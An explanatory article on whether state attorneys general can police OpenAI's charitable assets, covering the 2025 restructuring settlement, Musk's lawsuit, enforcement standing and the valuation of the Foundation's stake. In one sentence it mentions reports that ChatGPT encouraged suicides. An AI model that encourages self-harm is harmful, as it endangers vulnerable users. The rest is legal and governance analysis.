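# Can State Attorneys General Police OpenAI's Charitable Assets? The Views of Nonprofit-Law Scholars

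## What charity law requires of OpenAI, and what the states agreed to in 2025

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, a nonprofit corporation formed under Delaware law. A for-profit company, OpenAI Group, now builds and sells its AI models. The original charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received 26% of its shares in 2025. Because the Foundation is a charity, state attorneys general (AGs), the chief law officers of the states, have the main responsibility for ensuring that it uses its assets for its stated purpose. The relevant AGs are Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose a reorganisation that gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped profits.

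A few specialists in nonprofit law have followed the case closely. Rose Chan Loui runs UCLA law school's Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits, as its first executive director. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar and professor emerita at LMU Loyola Law School, is the Center's senior scholar in residence. Jill Horwitz, the Center's founding faculty director, is now emerita at UCLA and holds a chair at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law. Dana Brakman Reiser, Centennial Professor of Law at Brooklyn Law School, is an authority on social enterprises, firms that pursue both profit and social good.

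### A corporation without owners

The directors of a business corporation answer to its shareholders, but a charity has no shareholders. Nobody owns it, and nobody can take its surplus as a dividend or sell it and keep the proceeds. Its directors still owe fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty, but they owe them to the organisation "in light of its charitable purposes", as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, which summarises their 2024 Tax Notes article "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries". A director of OpenAI's nonprofit should therefore do what is best for investors or staff only if it also serves the charity's purpose.

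That purpose is stated in the charity's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. The three scholars quote it as "to provide for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", along with a promise that the technology will benefit the public. Later documents word the purpose differently. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which a group of lawyers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees sent to the two AGs in April, quotes a purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most work) benefits humanity. The two quotations presumably come from different versions of the certificate. The newer wording is in one way more demanding, because a charity could meet the older one by doing good AI research, while the newer one concerns how AGI turns out for everybody, whoever builds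 it. *An Open Letter* stresses that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission, even though OpenAI is trying to build it.

A charity's board that no longer wants to pursue its purpose could dissolve the charity or change the purpose to one that is easier to reconcile with making a profit. In either case, it must follow the bylaws and state law, which typically means notifying regulators. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz treat what then happens to the assets as two separate questions.

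The assets must stay in charity whichever route the board takes. Federal tax law similarly requires a tax-exempt charity in Delaware to state in its certificate of incorporation that whatever remains after its debts are paid will go to another exempt charity, or to government for public purposes.

The other question is whether the assets must keep serving OpenAI's own purpose rather than another charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a scholarship fund. The scholars say this depends on the state and on the restrictions attached to the particular assets. In Delaware, they report, the case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's purposes.

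If the assets only had to stay charitable, OpenAI's nonprofit could sell its AI business at a fair price and spend the money on clinics, and a regulator would only need to check the price. If the assets must serve OpenAI's stated purpose, a fair price is not enough. Control over the technology is itself one of the assets, so someone must also show that giving it up helps AGI benefit humanity. In a letter dated 6 December 2024 and obtained by CalMatters, California deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin used the language of the second, stricter view, citing clauses under which OpenAI's assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

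### From the 2015 charity to the reversal of May 2025

The founders and their backers, who included Elon Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, planned to pay for the research with gifts. The board later concluded that gifts and grants would not cover the cost, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm.

In the structure the Tax Notes scholars describe, the nonprofit owned and controlled a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general, or managing, partner of a partnership called OpenAI LP. Outside investors and employees held capped-return interests in the partnership. The partnership held most of another company, OpenAI LLC, with Microsoft as the minority owner, and OpenAI GP managed that company too. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole structure, however little of the money was the nonprofit's. Investors in the partnership signed an agreement accepting that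 the nonprofit's board would govern it in line with the charitable purposes. The operating agreement of OpenAI LLC advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The structure was carefully drafted, but the scholars worried that even the best-drafted structure would fail if directors didn't carry out their duties. That concern was tested in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the employees threatened to quit, and within days Altman was back and a new board was forming. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him were independent and had no stake in the for-profit entities. They seemed to worry that they could no longer supervise him, and Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that if that was their reason, they were acting responsibly. The scholars add that the employees' protest letter might have meant more if its signatories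 had not stood to gain from a company then worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI was trying to leave the structure. Horwitz told Fortune (2024) that when the two sides of such a venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority, and that the board is responsible for ensuring this first, followed by the regulators and the court. Jennings had opened a review on 9 October, three days before the article appeared. OpenAI published its plan at the end of December. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the business. A PBC is a Delaware company whose directors balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would hold shares and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

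The plan would also have reduced the AGs' power over the AI business, which they exercise through the charity. If the nonprofit had become only a minority shareholder, the AGs would still have supervised a large grant-making foundation, but they would have lost nearly all their say over the company.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would retain control, reversing its December plan, which had included no nonprofit control. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it attributed the decision to hearing from civic leaders and to "constructive dialogue" with the two AGs' offices. Jennings said she would review the new plan to see that it accorded with the charitable purpose and left the nonprofit with "appropriate control", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). The size of the reversal is debatable. The journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete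 thought the final plan gave OpenAI most of what it had wanted from the start, and the caps on investors' profits did disappear. But the AGs got nonprofit control restored without filing a lawsuit.

They also used the negotiations to assert a broad reading of the mission. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, both AGs wrote to the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. On that reading, charity law covers how a consumer product behaves in everyday use.

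### The October 2025 settlement

Neither AG endorsed the recapitalization, OpenAI's term for exchanging capped profit interests for ordinary shares. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The two states' conditions are very similar. California's main additional conditions concern keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in the state.

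**Control of the board.** The Foundation's control comes from a special class of share, Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation holds that stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The board can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole." The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) makes the same distinction. Some early coverage, including Obsolete's, reported that the Foundation had sole power to do both.

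Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI Group's certificate also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Although investors cannot choose a director, they can remove one they find too attached to the mission. The Foundation's block of shares makes such a vote harder to win.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, or amend its charter or bylaws in ways that disproportionately affect the Class N holder. These powers last only while the Foundation keeps the Class N stock, and the MOU lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give it up. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control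 the board, as Fortune (2026) noted.

**Mission and shareholder returns.** OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the Foundation. As a PBC, it would normally balance that mission against shareholders' returns. Under the settlement, however, its directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the "pecuniary interests of stockholders". The ordinary balancing applies to the rest of the business, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The MOU does not define "safety and security issues" beyond including whatever the Foundation's safety committee does, so the reach of the settlement's strongest rule depends partly on how much that committee takes on.

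OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow in carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but observed that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the company's certificate.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and OpenAI must give Bonta's office that contract. The committee's chair, initially the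 computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though other members may. The chair may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get. The committee's detailed authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain asked for it in November 2025.

When the settlement took effect, the Foundation's and the company's boards had the same members except Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's. The MOU requires a second Foundation-only director within a year. The other directors may serve on both boards, and must take annual training on the two sets of duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, as judged by the company's board.

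This looks like the weakest part of the design. The power to appoint and remove directors is little use if the people who hold it would be removing themselves, and Not For Private Gain made much the same complaint. The concern is partly answered by the fiduciary duties that the Foundation's directors owe to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, whatever other roles they hold. The MOU states these duties explicitly and gives an AG grounds to act against a director who neglects them. The Foundation can also use the company's staff, models and research free of charge, and if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

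Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter, or more often as needed. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Surrendering the Class N stock is not listed, but it would be hard to argue that it isn't a change of control. Bonta may hire experts to examine these transactions, and the Foundation pays their reasonable costs.

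An AG who objects to something in a notice from OpenAI cannot veto it, and can only try to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Disputes under the MOU go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta kept the option of going to court. The MOU relies on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, it ends only if both sides agree in writing, and the AG "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

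The AGs can now oversee less of OpenAI's business than they could under the 2019 structure, but they have stronger tools for doing so. Under that structure, the nonprofit managed the whole business, so the AGs could in principle question any decision it made. The Foundation's control is now strongest over safety and the choice of directors, but the AGs have gained written terms, scheduled meetings and a right to advance notice. Scholars disagree about who can enforce these obligations and with what resources, whether the charity received and keeps fair value, and whether charity law is a suitable way to govern a frontier AI company.

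## Who can enforce the charity's obligations, and with what resources

When a charity's leaders neglect its purpose, typically only its other directors and the state AG have standing, the legal right to sue. Brakman Reiser explained this rule in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, soon after Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024. Musk had left the board in 2018, so he was no longer a director. He was a large donor, but donors don't have shareholders' rights. Their money belongs to the charity once they give it, and they can sue over its use only if the terms of the gift allow it. Even then, they cannot challenge whether the charity as a whole is following its mission.

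### Standing in California and Delaware

Under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, those who may sue over a breach of charitable trust are the corporation itself (or a member suing in its name), an officer, a director, anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, and the AG. A charitable trust here means property whose holder has a legal duty to use it for a charitable purpose, and a reversionary interest is a right to get the property back if that use ends. The AG can also let a private person sue on the public's behalf as a relator, who normally pays for the case while the AG keeps control of it.

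Delaware has no comparable list for charitable corporations and relies mainly on common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. According to *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), donors cannot enforce a charitable trust under common law unless they reserved that right when they made the gift. The AG's role goes back to fifteenth-century England, where the Crown's attorney general brought cases to enforce charitable trusts.

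Most of the insiders who could sue OpenAI's leaders have little reason to. The directors would be challenging their own decisions, and most of them sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Enforcement is therefore left, in practice, to the two attorneys general.

Brakman Reiser nevertheless defends the rule. Charities pursue many missions, some divisive, and if any donor or member of the public could sue, a charity's opponents could drain its resources with nuisance suits. Competitors could use claims about directors' duties to extract value from the charity, and good directors would be harder to recruit. The concern about competitors applies unusually well to Musk, who founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023.

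But the rule only works if AGs do their job, and she doubts that they will. She calls them "notoriously underresourced", and a suit against OpenAI's leaders would mean taking on a huge industry and possibly infuriating several billionaires. Even an AG with grave concerns might decide that the legal costs and political fallout were too much. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz similarly warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the "depleted budgets" of state and federal regulators would make it hard to intervene effectively. Legislators could give AGs more money, but an AG who fears the political fallout may still not sue.

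### How many people do this work

The national staffing figures are old, but they support the worry about resources. Lott and colleagues, a team led from Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute (a Washington research organisation), made the first systematic study of state charity regulation in 2013 and 2014. They analysed the laws of 56 jurisdictions (states, territories and the District of Columbia), surveyed the offices responsible, and interviewed officials in 39 of them.

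The 48 jurisdictions that reported staffing had about 355 lawyers and support staff working on charities. Fifteen had less than one full-time post for this work, more than half had fewer than three, and only nine had ten or more. Staffing had been fairly stable since the 2008 recession, though the researchers noted that many offices could hardly have had fewer staff.

The offices were promised anonymity, so the results don't show how many people worked on charities in California or Delaware. California's office was presumably among the larger ones and Delaware's among the smaller.

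Few of these offices specialised in anything like the OpenAI case. In the interviews, 62% of officials named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement, while 36% named governance and 36% named the enforcement of trusts. Where a consumer protection division handles charity work, the same lawyer probably handles ordinary consumer cases too. In 59% of states, the main office shares oversight with another agency, and Cindy Lott told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that states work very little with the Internal Revenue Service. The Urban Institute later analysed the same data and found that an office's staffing is related to the scope of its enforcement.

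None of this measures how much enforcement happens. The survey didn't ask how often offices brought cases, and Lott told the Chronicle that much of the work takes place through direct contact with the charity and never reaches a court or the press.

Two state attorney general offices spent about a year reviewing OpenAI, with help from outside financial advisers, and got nonprofit control restored without suing.

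So the AGs were more effective than Brakman Reiser feared, but they had an advantage they may not have again. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to take part in its recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that the money it did raise was conditional on changing that structure soon. The AGs didn't need to win a lawsuit, because the threat of one, or even a long delay, could have cost OpenAI its funding. Now that the recapitalization is complete, an AG who objects to OpenAI's conduct may have to sue, which Brakman Reiser doubted an AG would do.

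### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit was the main test of whether a private person could enforce the charity's obligations in place of an attorney general. He withdrew his first suit, filed in California state court, and sued again in federal court in August 2024, initially bringing 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The central claim for charity law was that Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust and that the defendants had breached it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts the gifts at $38 million, though earlier reports put them at about $45 million.

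Musk named California Attorney General Bonta as a party to his suit against OpenAI, but Bonta's office asked the court to dismiss it from the case and took no position on the substance. The office also declined Musk's request to join the suit, and when he asked it to reconsider, a supervising deputy, Caitlin Noble, replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). Bonta's office was holding its own talks with OpenAI at the time, and joining Musk would have tied those talks to a competitor's lawsuit.

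On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until a trial. She called the question of whether his gifts had created a charitable trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), and that was not enough for an injunction. Musk had no written contract, but he had emails in which Altman and Brockman reassured him about their motives. The judge found these "highly suggestive" but not sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing the month before, she had asked why anyone would invest tens of millions of dollars without a contract, and Musk's lawyer answered that the relationship had been "built on trust".

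Several of Musk's other requests failed because he lacked standing, but his charitable trust claim did not fail on that ground. In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers accepted "for purposes of this motion" that he could sue as a settlor, the person who puts property into a trust. The American Law Institute's older summary of trust law, the Restatement (Second), does not let the settlor of a charitable trust enforce it, while the Restatement (Third) does. She cited California authorities that follow the newer version, and also cited a "modern trend in that direction".

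This is more generous to donors than the rule Brakman Reiser described. But the finding was provisional, and it helps only a donor whose gift created a trust, which most gifts to charities do not.

In her ruling, the judge said that if a trust existed, preventing its breach would be in the public interest, and she offered an expedited trial. In Wiblin and Chan Loui's *Emergency pod* (2025), a podcast interview recorded two days later, Chan Loui suspected that the order was partly a signal to the two AGs, who had standing regardless of what happened to Musk's case. Chan Loui may have been right, but the judge's sympathetic remarks all depended on a trust having existed, which the judge had not decided.

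In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers allowed claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment to proceed, along with a claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of fiduciary duty, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). Only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims against OpenAI remained when the trial opened in Oakland in late April, Tech Brew (2026) reported.

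The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) gives the fullest account of the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an early journal entry that said starting a for-profit and cutting Musk out would be "morally bankrupt". Altman and Brockman said Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to fold it into Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that his donations had come without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

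Musk sought money for the Foundation, not for himself. His expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that a win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit dismantled.

The jury decided none of this, because it found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. Musk said that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors sided with OpenAI on the first question on the verdict form and did not reach the others. Their verdict was only advisory,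 but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she said there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the verdict was "substantive" and not technical, because it meant that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. That may be a fair judgment of Musk, but it is not a finding about OpenAI. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), Ian Murray, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, and Alexandra Andhov, who holds a chair in law and technology at the University of Auckland, write that a verdict on a time limit determines when a court can hear a complaint, not whether the complaint was right. They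 also say the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules of nonprofit governance.

Musk might well have lost on the merits too. Anupam Chander, a Georgetown law professor writing alongside Brakman Reiser in 2024, thought OpenAI's founding commitments were too loose to support much of the case. In its 2015 certificate, OpenAI promised to open-source technology only "when applicable". The certificate also did not require every activity to benefit the public, and Chander noted that even a nonprofit can sell services to raise money. He was discussing the first suit, before the emails and journals came out at trial.

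California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue for breach of charitable trust, much longer than Musk had. A claim about the creation of the for-profit in 2019 could therefore remain open until 2029, so on those dates Attorney General Bonta would not have been barred for suing too late, as Musk was.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal point, so even if Musk won there, he would probably get another trial rather than a ruling on the mission. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* reported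 on 1 July 2026 that R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, would mediate Musk's antitrust claims and any others still without a final judgment.

### California's authority over a Delaware charity

Bonta's ten years are useful only if he has authority over OpenAI, and OpenAI has never fully conceded how far that authority goes. American courts generally apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations between a corporation and its directors. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets and argued that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI responded to many of their other arguments but put this one in a footnote, where it said that the parties could not "profitably" address it while they were cooperating. OpenAI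 can therefore still raise the objection if that cooperation ends.

California has a good case for authority over OpenAI's charitable assets. According to Lott and colleagues, AGs typically have authority over property committed to charitable purposes within their state and over the people entrusted with it, and OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco. OpenAI also says that it reported its 2019 restructuring to California's AG, which suggests that the office has some authority over it. Gonzalez Rogers cited California's list of eligible plaintiffs when she considered whether Musk could sue over this Delaware charity, although she did not settle the broader question.

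The 2025 MOU makes the dispute less important because OpenAI agreed to its terms and to have disputes about them heard in a San Francisco court. Bonta could sue under the agreement if OpenAI broke one of those terms. The internal affairs doctrine could still apply to a claim that the Foundation's directors had breached their fiduciary duties. Bonta would then probably have to argue the claim under Delaware law or leave it to Jennings.

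### Reopening the settlement

During the trial, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to look at the deal again. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition wrote to him that the trial had produced evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance by what they stood to gain. It also said that Altman's text messages with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and another Microsoft executive, Kevin Scott, raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. Coalition members suspected that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta during the review. They wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a check on whether the Foundation's governance and compliance with the MOU were adequate.

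The MOU doesn't appear to stop Bonta from doing this. He reserved all his rights, and proof that OpenAI had misled him would give him a strong reason to act. Getting a court to undo the recapitalization would be much harder. Investors have put in money because of it, and judges are reluctant to reverse a transaction that third parties have relied on, particularly one that two AGs reviewed and allowed. The coalition's evidence is also untested, because the jury never reached the allegations it was meant to support. A new valuation or stricter conditions on the board would be easier to get than a reversal.

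### Other ways to widen enforcement

Brakman Reiser ended her 2024 comment by calling for "creative solutions" to underenforcement without choosing one. One option is donor standing, which Gonzalez Rogers provisionally allowed. Large donors can afford lawyers and tend to remember what a charity promised them. But donor standing would give the richest donors the most influence, and Brakman Reiser objects that even a very large gift doesn't entitle the giver to decide what the charity is for. In Musk's case, the donor was also a competitor and sued too late.

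Relators would avoid some of this, since the AG can turn away a rival or a crank and take over a case that goes wrong. They would also save the state money. But an AG unwilling to upset OpenAI can refuse to appoint a relator.

In *Emergency pod*, Chan Loui said that a judge who thought an AG was holding back for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public. The judge would in effect be saying, "I'm not seeing the public's interest sufficiently protected here". But a judge can do this only in a case that is already before the court, and would have to conclude that an elected official was neglecting the job. That conclusion would have been hard to justify in 2025, when both AGs were reviewing OpenAI.

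A simpler remedy is to give the attorneys general more money. The MOU does a little of this by requiring the Foundation to pay for experts when Bonta's office examines certain major transactions, but not for the lawyers he would need to take OpenAI to court.

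## Whether the charity received fair value, and what rules govern its stake

Before accepting the recapitalization, the attorneys general needed to know the value of what the nonprofit was giving up. Most of it had never had a market price, and the charity's accounts did not reflect its value. The charity's 2024 tax return, filed under its new name, the OpenAI Foundation, lists net assets of about $14 million. Late that year, investors valued the business the charity controlled at $157 billion.

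### What had to be priced

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, as Chan Loui explained in ProMarket in April 2025. She put the total invested at more than $20 billion. If every dollar carried the highest cap, investors would collect $2 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. Later investors probably had lower caps, which would reduce that threshold. Chan Loui pointed out that new investors were insisting on removing the caps, which suggests that they thought profits could reach them and that the nonprofit's claim therefore had value.

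The nonprofit had also contributed intellectual property, since it did all of OpenAI's research until the for-profit arm took over in 2019. Much of that technology is now out of date, but later models were developed from it, so it is hard to determine how much of today's value comes from the nonprofit's work.

The nonprofit also had a kind of option on AGI, because Microsoft's licence was to end once OpenAI reached AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened. The recapitalization extended Microsoft's rights to 2032 and lets OpenAI Group sell AGI like any other product. In *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Tyler Whitmer called this a "poignant loss" for the public. Whitmer is a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statement on the deal.

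Control was the hardest asset to price, and Chan Loui doubts that any sum could make up for losing it. Most charities that own a business own it for the money. In her example, a charity runs a spaghetti factory and spends the profits on its real work. But the real work of OpenAI's nonprofit was supervising the development of AGI, and control of the company let it steer or stop a project. A rich foundation outside the company could only make grants, and it would know much less about what the company was doing.

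The law gives this argument some force. Under a doctrine called cy pres, a charity generally needs a court's permission to redirect its assets to a new purpose. The court first decides whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and then whether the new purpose is as close to the old one as possible. Chan Loui and Horwitz argued in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) that OpenAI could plead only impracticability, and that investors' dislike of nonprofit control was unlikely to be enough. The charity's purpose was to protect humanity, which doesn't require it to reach AGI first.

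According to Chan Loui, OpenAI maintained that it was changing its activities but keeping its purpose, because the nonprofit would spend its share of the profits on benefiting humanity. She thought this was plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but she thought OpenAI's purpose was too closely tied to control.

Even so, she and Horwitz were willing to consider a separation on strict conditions. The nonprofit would have to receive fair market value, including compensation for losing control and an interest in the company's expected growth, and enough liquid assets to operate. Most of its directors would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work should include monitoring AI companies and reporting on them. Chan Loui also accepted that a board might reasonably decide it could no longer impose its will on a company with so much outside investment.

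In ordinary takeovers, buyers pay extra for control. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* gives this premium as usually 20% to 30%, and occasionally as much as 70%. At a $300 billion valuation, those percentages made the nonprofit's control worth between $60 billion and $210 billion.

This is probably too simple. A buyer pays the premium only on the shares it buys, and the nonprofit was never entitled to all of the company's profits. The $300 billion valuation also partly reflected the expectation that the company would soon be free of nonprofit control. OpenAI raised $40 billion at that valuation in April 2025, and it could have had to return half if it didn't restructure by the end of the year. So the company was worth less under nonprofit control, and it isn't obvious which of the two values should determine what the nonprofit was owed for giving up that control.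 The higher one seems right, because that is what the buyers were getting. Michael Dorff, a business law scholar at UCLA, told Obsolete that if AGI was five years away, the answer could be "almost infinite amounts of money", and that the question would probably end up in court.

### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors, including xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Before then, Chan Loui had heard figures from about $37 billion to $80 billion. She said in comments carried by Voice of America that the bid "sets a marker for the valuation of the nonprofit's economic interests". OpenAI would have to justify using a lower figure.

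Her colleagues responded differently, according to summaries published by the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. Aprill called the bid "an enormous complication" for OpenAI's plan, since a charity's directors have a duty to sell its assets at fair market value. Horwitz thought the price was "secondary to the question of whether the board should sell." In her view, the directors could refuse any offer, however large, if selling would damage the mission. The news summary *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan* reports that they quickly refused this one.

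The $97.4 billion bid is weak evidence of value, because the bidders may have offered extra to make trouble for a rival. But it allows a rough check on the final terms. The bid was about 32% of the $300 billion valuation then under discussion, and it would have bought control as well. Removing a 30% control premium leaves about 25%. The Foundation later received 26% and kept much of its control.

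### Capped profits against ordinary shares

The recapitalization replaced the charity's claim on everything above the caps on investors' returns with a fixed proportion of the shares. If those returns were capped at a hypothetical $100 billion in total, the charity would receive everything OpenAI paid out beyond that amount under the old arrangement. With a 26% stake, it would instead receive 26% of everything OpenAI paid out.

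| Total payouts | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share at a flat 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $39 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The break-even point is about $135 billion, where the charity gets $35 billion either way. Below that it does better with shares, and above it the capped arrangement soon becomes far more valuable.

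Uncertainty also raises the value of the capped arrangement to the charity, relative to a 26% stake. If, under the same invented cap, OpenAI had a 90% chance of paying out $50 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $1 trillion, the average payout would be $145 billion. The charity would get $90 billion on average under the cap and about $38 billion from the stake. If OpenAI were certain to pay out $145 billion, the stake would still bring in about $38 billion, but the capped claim would bring in only $45 billion. The old capped terms were worth most if there was a small chance of enormous success, which is roughly how OpenAI's founders saw AGI.

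The example leaves out several things that favour the shares. The real caps were much higher than $100 billion, so OpenAI would have to succeed on a far larger scale before the old terms paid better. The Foundation can sell shares long before the company has paid its investors trillions of dollars. And if investors had refused to put more money into a capped company, there might have been much less to share. New share issues will dilute the 26%, although under the old terms new investors would also have been paid before the nonprofit. The example also leaves out the value of control and of the warrant that came with the shares.

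### What the Foundation received

In October 2025 the Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, the stake first proposed was roughly 10% to 20%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's valuation rises tenfold in 15 years.

OpenAI had not disclosed the warrant's full terms when Whitmer discussed it. The warrant might depend on the company's total valuation or on its share price. A share-price test would be harder to meet, because a company can raise its valuation by selling new shares without making existing ones worth more. The increase might count if it happens at any time in the 15 years, or only if it still holds at the end. The most important term is the number of shares the Foundation would get. The warrant is meant to pay off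 in the same extreme successes as the old capped claim, but outsiders can't tell how much of that claim it replaces without that number.

The two AGs hired their own financial advisers to check that the deal was fair to the nonprofit. That was an improvement on late 2024, when Chan Loui knew that the nonprofit had its own lawyers but had seen no independent valuation. Neither office appears to have published its advisers' calculations, so outsiders can't tell what they assumed about the caps or the chances of reaching AGI. Based on public information, 26% looks defensible for a charity that kept the power to choose the company's directors, though it would look low if the charity had sold control outright.

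The Foundation's first tax filing since the recapitalization gives a larger figure. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times story of 1 December 2026 quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

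The published figures differ because they cover different dates and assets. The $130 billion is the value of the 26% stake in October 2025. The $140.2 billion is the value of the equity two months later, and implies a company worth about $540 billion if the stake was still 26%. The $167 billion also includes rights to further shares, which are not part of the 26%. Those rights are presumably the warrant, and IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes them as warrants. If they are the warrant, the filing values it at nearly a fifth as much as the shares.

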